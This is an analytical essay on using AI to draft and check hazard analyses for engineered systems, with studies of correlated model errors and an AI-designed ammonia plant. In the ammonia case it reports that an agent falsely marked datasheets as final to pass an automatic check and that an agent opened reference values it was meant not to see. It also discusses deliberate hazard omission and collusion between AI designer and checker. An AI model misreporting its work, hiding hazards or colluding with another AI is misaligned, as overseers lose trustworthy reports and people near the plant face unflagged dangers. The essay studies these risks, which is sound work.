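Toomey and Cardenas (2026), in *The AI Consultant*, tried the same order in a University of South Florida course with about 65 chemical engineering students. Teams first did a HAZOP of a hydrogenation reactor by hand, and the instructors shared the combined results with the class. Each student then had ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot produce a HAZOP of the same reactor and a diagram of its pipes and instruments.

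The students reported that the AI suggested deviations they might otherwise have overlooked, such as reverse flow and a vacuum that forms as the reactor cools. A vacuum can draw in air, which can form an explosive mixture with hydrogen. The AI divided the process into 12 or more nodes, compared with about six in the students' own work, but several of its guide words didn't apply. Its diagrams were worse, and some showed cooling water flowing into the product stream.

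This was a classroom exercise without a control group, and Toomey and Cardenas used ChatGPT to look for trends in the students' answers. The students might also have thought of reverse flow if they had spent the extra time on their own HAZOP. Even so, a student who has already worked out how the reactor's pipes connect is well placed to notice that a diagram is nonsense. Someone who started from the AI's diagram might have analyzed a plant that could never work.

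Software designers can also have the AI ask for criticism. Tetteh and colleagues made this a principle of their STPA tool. After each major section, the model must ask the engineer what to add, remove or change, and what needs more detail. Another principle requires it to state that it may have missed hazards in specific areas and to ask the engineer for any others.

Such questions probably help reviewers who would otherwise just approve the list. But the engineer sees them only after reading the list, and the model determines which areas they cover. If they are about electrical faults in the water heater, the engineer will think about electrical faults and may not consider bacteria, which the model may have missed too. Asking the engineer an open question before showing any output would avoid this, but it would lose some of the speed that makes the tool attractive.

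### AI in HAZOP workshops

Companies that sell HAZOP software have already built these arrangements into their products. *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* (Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, 2024) reviewed 18 products through demonstrations, trials and conversations with their makers. Ten provided little more than templates, six added libraries of guide words and typical causes, and only two used AI. The market has probably changed since then, but the users' complaints are still informative.

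One of the two AI products came from Salus Technical, a British engineering consultancy, whose staff built the first version in five days. Its founder, Jamieson, describes the project in a 2023 article, *AI’s Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*. A user enters the equipment, chemicals and operating conditions of one node, and the software produces a list of relevant past incidents, questions for the team to discuss, and a partly completed HAZOP table.

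These outputs might affect a team quite differently. The team has to work out the answer to a question such as "What happens if the cooling water stops?", but a completed table row already includes one. If Siddique is right, the questions should narrow the team's thinking less than the table does. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would be fairly easy to do. In a later interview for Chemical Processing's *Can an AI copilot streamline HAZOPs*, Jamieson described the tool mainly as a source of questions and past incidents, with people making the final decisions.

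More than 150 companies signed up for a free trial, but many users wanted evidence that the tool worked across a range of applications before relying on it. Users complained most about having to type in every piece of equipment. Jamieson writes that however carefully his team tuned the instructions, some invented content always remained, such as a failure that could not happen. The examples supplied with the tool included a storage tank and an offshore well test. Elhosary and colleagues found that it became less accurate when a process differed from these examples, which is a serious limitation for novel designs.

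The other AI product, Vysus Group's HAZOP Assistant, analyzes hazards using a model of how material and energy flow through a plant. Elhosary and colleagues report generally positive feedback, though users still needed experienced people to interpret complex scenarios. Vysus Group (2025) claims that the software analyzes 70% of the scenarios before the workshop begins and can shorten the HAZOP of a medium-sized unit by up to 35%. The company suggests that the team use the time saved to discuss high-risk scenarios and those without safeguards.

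Starting from a HAZOP prepared by software seems a sensible use of experts' time, but it relies on the software to recognize which scenarios deserve discussion. Boeing wrongly assumed that a short circuit in one cell of the 787's battery would not spread to other cells. A similar mistake in a prepared HAZOP would make a dangerous scenario look harmless, and a team in a hurry might pass over it.

Kenexis' *Improving HAZOP Quality and Decreasing Time Using Large Language Models* describes a different use, in which the team holds its discussion as usual and a language model turns the transcript into the written report. Kenexis claims that this cuts the time for a HAZOP by more than half while maintaining or improving the quality of the report. The team finishes its discussion before the model writes anything, so an AI draft can't narrow what the team considers. The main new risk is that the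 model records something the team didn't say, which participants should be able to notice.

Both companies sell these products, and their claims are about time. A fair test would also compare how many hazards teams find with and without the software. Siddique reports that some vendors and consultants claim even larger savings, of 60 to 80% of the effort for certification. If managers plan their schedules around such numbers, they may cut the time for finding hazards as well as the time for typing.

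Finding trends in past recommendations may seem clerical, but it can require judgment too. *Evaluating the Limitations of Generative AI in the Analysis of PHA Recommendations* (2025) describes an attempt to use AI to find trends in 800 recommendations from process hazard analyses, which are safety reviews that chemical plants carry out. The AI had trouble identifying the trends accurately and putting them in context. A company that used such a summary to decide where to improve its safety program could overlook a recurring problem, even though people had done all the original analyses.

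People can also trust an AI too little. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) discusses both over-reliance on language models in safety engineering and unwarranted rejection of them. Siddique's formula for analyses where the person goes first includes this risk, because a reviewer who rejects 30% of the AI's correct suggestions loses those hazards. An engineer who has just deleted ten silly entries might easily delete a valid one that looks silly.

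### What standards bodies and regulators ask for

Safety standards such as ISO 26262 already have rules for software tools, because a faulty tool can introduce a fault into a product. Engineers "qualify" a tool by showing that they can rely on its output for a particular purpose. Siddique argues that this approach doesn't suit AI-written hazard analyses, because it was designed for software that gives the same output every time and whose output is either right or wrong. A hazard list can lead reviewers to overlook missing hazards even when every entry is correct.

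International standards bodies are drafting ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for AI and functional safety. Its first part sets requirements for AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that people use to design, develop and verify safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN. The last of these is the most relevant to an AI that drafts hazard analyses. The comment period for the draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on April 11, 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

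An annex to the first part deals with AI-based software tools. Siddique criticizes the draft for assuming a single workflow, in which the AI produces something and a person checks it. He wants the standard to distinguish between ways of dividing the work and to require more evidence from companies that start with an AI draft. That seems reasonable, but his numbers are too uncertain for a standard to adopt as limits.

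British law is less prescriptive. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, explains that most of the legislation it enforces sets objectives without specifying how to meet them. HSE considers the use of AI in designing workplace machinery part of its remit. A manufacturer would therefore have to show that its machine is safe, whether or not an AI helped with the hazard analysis. HSE reports in its plans for 2026/27 that it has studied the use of AI in process safety, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute. In March 2026, HSE's *Health and safety updates* (2026) invited engineers and safety professionals to take a survey about how they use AI tools in their decisions. The answers could show how common it is to work from an AI draft, but not which hazards the respondents missed.

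Siddique proposes that the independent assessors who review a company's safety work ask how people and AI divided each part of the analysis, whether the AI is good enough for that arrangement, and where each entry came from. Assessors can't learn this from the finished table, because a table that engineers worked out themselves can look identical to one they merely approved. A company could provide much of this information with little effort by having its engineers save a dated copy of their own hazard list before they open the AI's.

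## Is it circular to trust an AI about hazards in AI-made designs?

An engineer's own hazard list, saved before anyone opens the AI's, is a good safeguard if the engineer understands the design. If an AI made the design too, perhaps nobody on the team understands it well enough to write such a list. The team could ask an AI to find the hazards, but they would then be relying on the kind of system whose work they wanted to check.

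### The argument

The objection goes like this:

1. People cannot foresee all the effects of a design that an AI has made.
2. They therefore ask an AI to list its hazards.
3. The list is worth having only if this AI is competent enough to find the hazards and candid enough to report them.
4. People wanted a list because they doubted that the designer, also an AI, was competent and candid.
5. So they can trust the list only if they have already settled the doubt that made them ask for it.

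The claim about foresight doesn't require an AI cleverer than its users. AI agents produce more revisions of a design than an engineer can read, as Schweidtmann (2026) points out in *ChemE-as-Code*.

An AI checker can find hazards that an AI designer missed if the two make different mistakes, so doubting the designer doesn't require doubting the checker equally. Suppose an AI produces 100 designs, 20 of which contain a serious hazard, and the checker normally finds 70% of such hazards. If its mistakes are unrelated to the designer's, it finds 14 and misses six. If ten of the 20 hazards come from a gap in knowledge that the checker shares, it finds only seven of the other ten and misses 13 in total. If it shares all of the designer's gaps, it misses all 20, and each of those designs gets a reassuring report. The check is worthless only in this last case. In the others, its value depends on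 how much the two sets of mistakes overlap, which experiments can measure.

### Four ways the list can fail

*Shared ignorance* means the designer and the checker both lack a fact. Suppose an AI sets the water heater to 40 °C to save energy and lacks the fact that *Legionella* grows in lukewarm water. A checker that also lacks this fact will approve the setting. A different AI might have it, and engineers can supply it in a document. For a new material that nobody has used, there may be no such document and no AI that has the relevant facts, so the engineers have to run tests.

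A *shared wrong picture of the system* can mislead a checker that knows all the relevant science. The designing AI and the checking AI may both know that hot water rises, but if they work from a file that describes the tank as evenly mixed, neither will object to a thermometer at the bottom. A different AI given the same file would probably make the same mistake.

Tetteh and colleagues found some evidence of this when they had their STPA tool analyze its own design from descriptions of different lengths. A 66-word description mentioned the log of calls to the language model but not the comparison between several models, and the analysis covered the log but missed the comparison. The analysis raised four of the eight safeguards the researchers were looking for. A 490-word description of the same components led to all eight. Length wasn't the only factor, since a 227-word version led to just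 three.

A fixed list of functions can also lead different AIs to miss the same hazard. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper on robots that follow open-ended instructions, criticizes earlier hazard analysis tools for starting from a list such as "navigate" and "lift" and looking up the associated risks in historical data. An analysis of "lift" based on dropped boxes would not cover a request to lift a pan of hot oil over a toddler's head, whichever AI wrote the analysis.

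A checker can also *favor its own work*. It detects the hazard but underrates it, because the design resembles what it would have produced. A different AI may well be stricter, and so may the same AI if nobody tells it who made the design. More information about the tank would do little to correct this.

*Deliberate omission* is the most speculative of the four. Here the AI knows about the hazard but leaves it out to serve some aim of its own.

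| Failure | Would a different AI help? | Would different information help? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ignorance | Only if it knows the missing fact | Yes, if documents, tests or service can supply the fact |
| Shared wrong picture | Not if it works from the same description | Yes, especially measurements of the real system |
| Favoring one's own work | Probably | Not much |
| Deliberate omission | Only if it has no reason to leave out the hazard too | No, because the AI already knows about the hazard |

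Having a second AI from another developer check the hazard analysis can help with favoritism, but it does much less to correct misunderstandings of the system. For a novel design, those misunderstandings are probably the greater danger, because nobody has yet checked them against a working machine. A second AI also doesn't reliably prevent deliberate omissions.

### Checking a hazard without trusting its author

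The best reply to the circularity argument is that engineers don't have to trust whoever names a hazard. If an AI warns that the heater's thermometer sits in the coldest part of the tank, an engineer can check by holding a second thermometer at the outlet. The result doesn't depend on who gave the warning. A list from an unreliable author can therefore be worth having, as long as it contains enough real hazards to justify the time spent on the false ones.

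Software can do some of this checking. Liang and Sin see potential in combining AI-written HAZOP worksheets with process simulation, which could test whether a suggested cause produces the suggested deviation.

Mathematics separates a claim from its author even more cleanly. Suppose an AI designs a new controller for the water heater, and let x be the difference between the thermometer's reading and the setpoint. With this controller, x changes at the rate

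dx/dt = −0.1x

where t is in minutes. To show that the temperature settles, the AI offers the quantity V = x² and calculates

dV/dt = 2x × dx/dt = −0.2x²

This is negative unless x is zero, so the difference keeps shrinking. Anyone who knows some calculus can verify the proof without knowing who wrote it. *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (2025) describes a system that applies this idea to controllers designed to limit the effect of outside disturbances. Language models set up the mathematical problem, and the resulting controller has a formal certificate.

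Such a proof applies only to the equation. If the thermometer is at the bottom of the tank, x describes the cold water there, so the water at the outlet can scald someone even though the proof is valid.

### What silence is worth

If the AI leaves out a hazard, the engineer has nothing to test. Yet managers and regulators use a hazard catalog partly as evidence that nothing serious is missing, and that use depends heavily on the AI's reliability.

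Let p be the probability, before the analysis, that the design has a serious hazard the team doesn't know about. Let d be the probability that the AI would name such a hazard if there were one. If the AI names none, the probability that one exists is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the probability p that a design has a particular hazard is 30% before the AI analyzes it, and let d be the probability that the AI would report the hazard if it existed. If the AI doesn't report it, the probability of the hazard falls to 4% when d is 90%, to 18% when d is 50%, and only to 28% when d is 10%. Since d depends on both the AI's competence and its candor, the two qualities in doubt, the circularity argument is largely right about hazards the AI doesn't report. It doesn't apply to a hazard that a test has confirmed, which is real whatever d is.

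Engineers can check some of an AI's omissions if the AI has to explain them. In Tetteh's tool, the AI must give a reason for every type of unsafe control action it considers irrelevant, so an engineer can at least read the reason and disagree. This works only for commands that appear in the control structure.

They can also estimate d by planting known hazards in a copy of the design and counting how many the AI names. The estimate applies to hazards like the planted ones, so it depends heavily on who chose them.

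### An ammonia plant that an AI designed

In October 2026, Schweidtmann, a chemical engineer at Delft University of Technology, had AI agents design an ammonia plant and write its HAZOP. The plant would make 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day from natural gas in the Rotterdam area. Every session used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which acted as designer, HAZOP author or reviewer depending on its instructions. Schweidtmann wrote the brief, set the budget and made the decisions that the agents referred back.

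The engineering stage took about 27 hours. It produced a simulation, 14 sheets of piping and instrumentation diagrams, a 3D layout, and a HAZOP with 72 scenarios in 16 sections of the plant. The HAZOP cost $11.83, including the AI reviews, or about 16 cents per scenario. No independent engineer has reviewed the design, and no HAZOP team has met to discuss the scenarios.

One scenario closely resembles the water heater's faulty thermometer. A furnace heats tubes in which natural gas reacts with steam. If the temperature controller reads too low, the furnace burns too much fuel, and the tubes exceed their design temperature and rupture. The design includes a high-temperature alarm, but the AI did not count it as a safeguard because it belongs to the same control loop that caused the problem. The AI proposed an independent shutdown and a temperature measurement on the tubes' surface.

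An engineer can check this scenario without deciding whether to trust Claude. They can look at the diagrams to see whether the alarm and the controller depend on the same instrument, and calculate how hot the tubes would get.

The AI reviewers also found real defects in the designers' work. In 26 review sessions, they recorded 93 findings and sent work back 13 times. They noticed that the designers had not considered a ruptured tube in heat exchangers with a large pressure difference between the two sides. In a small example of an agent making its work look more finished than it was, one agent had marked equipment datasheets as final so that an automatic check would count them. Another session of the same model reported this.

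A check by the same model has some value, because separate sessions with different instructions evidently don't make all the same mistakes. Schweidtmann nevertheless considers the reviewers "not independent". The reviewers' findings show which mistakes Claude can spot in its own designs, and an engineer might spot different ones.

Nobody knows how many serious scenarios are missing from the 72. Schweidtmann planted faults in the design to test the project's automatic checks, which are ordinary software rules, but did not test the HAZOP this way. The checks caught all 19 faults written by those who knew the rules, but identified only four of the 12 that a separate AI session wrote without seeing the rules. The eight they failed to identify included a relief valve set to open above its vessel's design pressure and a drum at −33 °C made of plain carbon steel, which can become brittle in the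 cold.

These results show how much an estimate of d depends on the planted faults. The 19 faults suggest a d close to 100%, so a clean report would seem to rule out almost any further problem. With the 12 harder faults, d is one third, and a clean report would lower a 30% probability of a serious fault only to 22%. Even the harder set contains only faults that an AI could think of. Researchers could get a first estimate of d for the HAZOP itself by planting similar faults in the diagrams and having an AI repeat the HAZOP.

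In another test, an agent raised the plant's capacity by 20% without enlarging any pipes or vessels. The conventional automatic checks reported no errors, but the agent reported that the flow in 36 lines now exceeded their design velocity and that it would not trust its own cost estimate. An engineer can confirm the velocity warning by dividing each line's flow by the cross-sectional area of its pipe.

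### Where designer and checker shared a picture

The HAZOP's author and the designers worked from the same files, so an error in those files could mislead both. The simulation calculates the properties of gas mixtures with a method that nobody had benchmarked for most of the mixtures in the plant. The agents had wanted to use another method, but the simulation software could not run it.

Such an error could matter for safety. In the simulation, the part of the plant that makes the ammonia is extremely sensitive to the amount of air. Feeding in 0.15% more air lowers the hydrogen-to-nitrogen ratio from 2.99 to 2.72, because the surplus nitrogen can hardly escape and builds up. With 0.9% more, the ratio falls to 1.80 and the flow around the loop rises by a third. If the simulation understated this effect, the designer and the HAZOP author might both dismiss a small excess of air as harmless.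 Another company's AI would draw the same conclusion from the same simulation, but measurements from an existing ammonia plant could expose the error.

Schweidtmann compared eight of the design's overall figures, such as energy use and pressure, with published data on ammonia plants and found them plausible. The agents were not supposed to see the reference values while they worked, but one opened a document containing some of them. There was no sign that this agent had adjusted the design to match them, though this cannot be ruled out.

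The agents also followed shared instruction files for tasks such as choosing a separation method or carrying out a HAZOP. An error in one of these files would remain even if the AI were replaced, and Schweidtmann warns that it could spread to many designs at once.

Making ammonia from natural gas is among the best-documented processes in chemical engineering, so this was an easy case. Engineers who review the plant can use decades of failure records. For a novel process, Schweidtmann expects AI systems to default to familiar layouts and to lack data on reactions and materials. The automatic checks, which are based on established practice, might also flag a sound new idea as an error.

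### Is checking easier than inventing?

Writers on AI safety have debated the same problem for much more powerful systems. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay published by MIRI, an AI safety research institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people cannot inspect the output of an AI smarter than themselves and tell whether its consequences will be good. His reasons are that the output acts on a world people only partly understand, and that a plan worth getting from such an AI would rely on facts they don't know, since otherwise they could have made the plan themselves.

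His example is an air conditioner shown to people in the thirteenth century. Even with a correct drawing, they would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses physical laws they don't know.

The example also shows that people can check some of an AI's warnings without understanding the design, which the circularity argument leaves out. Suppose the machine contains ammonia, a good refrigerant that is poisonous to breathe. If the AI warned them that a leak could kill, they could test this by opening a pipe next to a caged bird, without knowing any thermodynamics. But they would have no reason to run the test if the AI hadn't mentioned the danger.

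Yudkowsky doesn't think a second AI would solve the problem. He imagines one AI that designs microscopic machines and another that checks them, each with its own secret goal. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that approves the design. This is an extreme case of deliberate omission, and it requires AIs that can verify each other's commitments. In a hazard analysis today, a hazard is much more likely to be missing because of ignorance or a misunderstanding of the system.

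Paul Christiano (2022), another AI safety researcher, writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that the claim that people could not verify an AI's proposals is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He says that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field. He mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them at length, but engineers will recognize this one from experience. It may take years to invent a better battery but only an afternoon to measure how much energy it stores.

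But that measurement only shows whether the battery meets its specification. Ruling out serious hazards may be harder than inventing the battery, since the inventor needed only one design that works and the checker has to consider every way it could do harm. Christiano's claim is therefore convincing for checking specifications and individual hazards that somebody has named, but much less convincing for checking that no hazard has been missed.

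His own proposal makes good use of the easy part. Developers would train and select systems for their ability to raise compelling objections to other systems' proposals, rather than rely on an AI checker's goodwill. If they rewarded only hazards that a test had confirmed, a checker would gain nothing by withholding one, which should raise d.

The reward would not cover hazards that take a long time to appear, such as a coating that causes cancer after 20 years. Christiano acknowledges a similar problem, that people cannot recognize the consequences of some harmful actions for many years. He also accepts that an AI might tamper with sensors in ways people could not detect even after a very long examination.

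### Moving the trust to a model of the world

Another proposal, from 2024, would make the AI's honesty matter less. Its supporters call it guaranteed safe AI, and it has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how a system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

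For the water heater, the world model would be a set of equations for heat and flow in the tank, and the specification would be that the outlet water stays below 90 °C. The verifier would have to prove this for every flow rate and every inlet temperature from 5 to 60 °C. Such a proof guards against overlooked hazards better than any hazard list, because it covers every case in the world model, including those nobody thought of.

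But the proof covers only what the world model and the specification include. If the equations treat the tank as evenly mixed, the design passes even with the misplaced thermometer. If the specification mentions only scalding, a setpoint at which bacteria grow also passes. And if an AI wrote the equations, the engineers have to decide whether to trust them. Equations are still better than a bare list because the engineers can compare their predictions with measurements, but they cannot confirm in the same way that the equations include everything that matters.

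Recent engineering work gives some support to both sides. The certified controllers of 2025 are a small working example of proofs that don't depend on trusting the AI. Schweidtmann, however, expects the cost of first drafts to fall much faster than the cost of checking them. If an engineer needed 15 minutes to check each of the ammonia plant's 72 scenarios, the review would take 18 hours and cost far more than the $11.83 spent on having the AI write them. Checking the scenarios might still be easier for a person than inventing them, but it would be the slow and expensive part of the project.

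Tetteh and colleagues address circularity by asking "who analyses the analyser?" They first carried out an STPA of AI-based safety tools and derived eight safeguards from it, such as logging every call to the language model and blocking reports with unresolved errors. Then they had their tool analyze itself. Its analysis included all eight safeguards when it used a pair of strong models, and three when it used a weaker pair.

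The tool probably did more than repeat the eight safeguards included in its instructions for these runs, because in a separate comparison it raised six of them when its instructions included none and only three when they included all eight. The tool can evidently identify real weaknesses in its own design, and a programmer can confirm each one in the code. But the researchers scored the analysis against their own list, so the scoring could not reveal a ninth weakness that both they and the tool had missed.

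### Human reviewers are trained alike too

If the circularity argument ruled out AI checkers, it would rule out human ones too. A company that doubts an engineer's design asks another engineer to check it, who has usually learned from similar textbooks and works with the same standards and simulation software. Human reviewers do share blind spots. For example, the independent reviewers of the fertilizer plant's HAZOP missed the same requirement as the team that wrote it.

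Companies can judge human reviewers by their track record instead of relying on their word alone. Engineers have reviewed many designs that later went into service, and investigators have traced some of the failures back to the reviews. An established industry therefore has a rough idea of how often its reviewers miss something serious. AI reviewers have almost no such record yet, and the human record is also a poor guide for a novel design.

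Two people are also likely to differ more than two sessions of the same AI. The two London hospital teams each listed 50 failures and had only 17 in common, which makes either list look unreliable, but together they found 83 different ones. A popular AI model could miss the same hazard in thousands of designs, whereas an engineer's blind spot affects only the few designs that the engineer reviews. Schweidtmann also notes that if one agent drafts a design and another accepts it, no person has taken responsibility for it, although engineering codes assume that somebody has.

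AI reviewers are easier to trust than human ones in one respect, because they can be tested more than any human team would accept. Researchers can plant a thousand hazards in copies of old designs, have an AI review the designs overnight, and repeat the test whenever the developer releases a new version. This could give a more precise estimate of d than any company has for its own engineers, at least for the kinds of hazards that people know how to plant.

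## Experiments on whether AI checkers share the designer's blind spots

How well an AI checker protects against an AI designer's mistakes depends on how often the two make the same ones. Software engineers studied this overlap long before language models existed, because they hoped to make programs safer by having several people each write a separate version.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

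In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program without talking to one another, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. As with backup units in an aircraft, the method works best if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write an anti-missile program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a separate, heavily tested program.

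The programs were good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed together, and on two of those tests eight did. The number to expect from independent failures follows from each program's own failure rate:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

Over a million tests, this gives about 126 shared failures, a tenth of the actual number.

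Some of the shared mistakes were simple. The program had to recognize when three points lie on a straight line, which means the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blame a poor understanding of geometry, since the specification was clear. About half of all the faults they found involved two or more programs. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them.

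Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson complain in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics misdescribed it. A repetition forty years later makes the result more credible and extends it to AI.

### The same task for AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 "programmers", 48 of which produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Of those programs, 27 never failed in the million tests that followed. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

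The most common fault again concerned geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. Agents built on different models and writing in different programming languages made the same mistake.

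Voting still helped, as groups of three programs failed on 131 tests on average, against 387 for single programs. But one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Voting eliminates such a program's failures because the other two in its group outvote it. Voting can't correct for a fault that two programs in a group share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 tests.

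Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found similar results across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, but it would have reached about 0.95 if the programs had failed independently. Voting achieved 44% of the possible gain overall, and less than 30% when all the programs in a group came from one model. Using different models clearly helps, but it still achieves less than half of the possible gain.

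### Agreement on wrong answers

Writing a program and checking one are different but related tasks. A checker that would have made the designer's error will probably approve the mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. That baseline is somewhat low, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, for people as well as for models. More worryingly, the more accurate two models were, the more often they agreed on their errors, even if they came from different companies.

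The researchers also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the grader accepted any wrong answer it would have given itself. A hazard checker could fail in the same way. If the designing AI and the checking AI have both learned the false claim that *Legionella* dies at 40 °C, the checker will accept a water heater set to 40 °C, even if it has no bias toward the designer.

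Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree a lot simply by being right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. Even if their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions. An older measure of similarity takes this into account:

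similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 91% of the questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. A similarity of zero would mean their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement, and applied it to 130 models. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

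Both papers are from 2025 and use multiple-choice questions, so they are weak evidence of how similar the newest models' hazard lists would be. Some of the agreement between strong models could also come from errors in the answer key, because when the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are both marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test of numerical estimates and found that faulty reference answers were not the main source of the shared errors.

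### Why three estimates can be worth little more than one

Shared errors matter for numbers as well as lists. An engineer who needs an occurrence score for a part with no service record might ask several models and average their answers. If the errors of N estimators all have the same correlation r with one another, the average is only as good as that of a smaller number of independent estimators:

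equivalent number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, the error correlation was 0.91 between two answers from the same small model and 0.59 between answers from different small models. The table shows the formula's results for these figures, using 0.2 for people.

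| Estimators | Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent estimators |
|---|---|---|
| 30 answers from one small model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 30 different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Three large models | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Three people | 0.2 | 2.1 |

By this calculation, two or three people would add more to an occurrence estimate than thirty small models. This advantage comes only from how much the estimators differ, so thirty well-informed models could still produce a better estimate than three people who know nothing about the part.

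### Estimating what two checkers missed

Engineers can use the overlap between two hazard lists to estimate how many hazards are on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose one checker finds 60 hazards and another finds 50, with 40 in common. The second checker found 40 of the first one's 60 hazards, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all the hazards, and that came to 50, there must be 75 altogether:

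total = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

The two lists contain 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different hazards, so about five seem to be missing.

Now suppose the design has another 25 hazards that neither checker could find, perhaps because both lack the same fact about a new material. The three numbers in the formula would not change, so the engineers would still estimate that five hazards were missing when the true number was 30.

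Checkers that are too similar make the result look even more reassuring. If two sessions of one model each list 50 hazards and share 48, the formula estimates a total of 52, which is the number they have already found. The London hospital teams also listed 50 failures each but shared only 17. They had found 83 between them, and the formula would estimate a total of 147. That estimate is rough because the teams worked at different levels of detail, but the hospital would at least have known that many failures might be missing.

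An experiment on AI reviewers shows how far off the formula can be. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and plant five errors in each. Reviewers then looked for the 150 errors. In one comparison, a fresh session of Claude found 56 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives

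total = 56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102

The reviewers had found 85 different errors, so this suggests that 17 were missing. The real number was 65.

Two independent reviewers with these success rates would have found about 24 of the same errors, instead of 35. The extra 11 were enough to make the estimate almost useless. They don't explain most of the missed errors, though, since two independent reviewers of the same ability would still have missed about 54. Overlap and low ability would both matter in a hazard analysis, but engineers can at least detect a weak reviewer by planting errors and counting how many it finds.

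Some of the 65 may not have been missed. A program matched the findings to the planted errors partly by comparing words, but the errors were described in Korean and Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English.

### Is a different model a better checker?

In Song's experiment, checkers from two different models found more errors than two checkers from the same model. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64 of the errors, or 43%, while one Claude session and one GPT-5.4 session found 85, or 57%.

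That result may be due to GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than to its coming from another company. Two GPT-5.4 sessions found 76 of the 145 errors that could be compared, and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a different company, found fewer errors than Claude did when checking its own work. A team that replaces a strong checker with a weak one for the sake of independence could therefore miss more hazards.

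Every reviewer was much worse at noticing omissions than factual errors. Claude found 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the missing functions, and GPT-5.4 found 58% and 21%. This is a bad sign for hazard analysis, where the most dangerous mistake is often an omission.

AI reviewers from other companies also had gaps in their own knowledge. In 136 of their 1,995 false alarms, they seem to have claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist, perhaps because it was missing from their training data. A checker might dismiss a new component in the same way.

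Giving a checker more information can help more than adding another model. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested twelve AI reviewers. One system had to fetch the cited papers and check their contents. In astrophysics, it caught 47% of the errors about cited work, while no other system caught more than 27%. The advantage disappeared in machine learning, apparently because the models already knew the literature well enough.

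Being able to run code also helped. With the same detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers when it could only read them, and 91% when it could also run code. Its training was the same in both cases, but with code it no longer had to rely on its own arithmetic. For a novel design there may be no paper to fetch, and measurements on a prototype would have to take its place.

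The share of errors found also differed by about 50 percentage points between the best and worst of three leading models given identical instructions. Anyone choosing a checker should probably test how well it finds errors before considering who made it.

### Favoring familiar work

Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models favor text they have written themselves. Goel and colleagues found that using a judge from another model family solves only part of the problem. When nine models judged the answers of 39 others, the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy.

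In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked the less accurate model higher.

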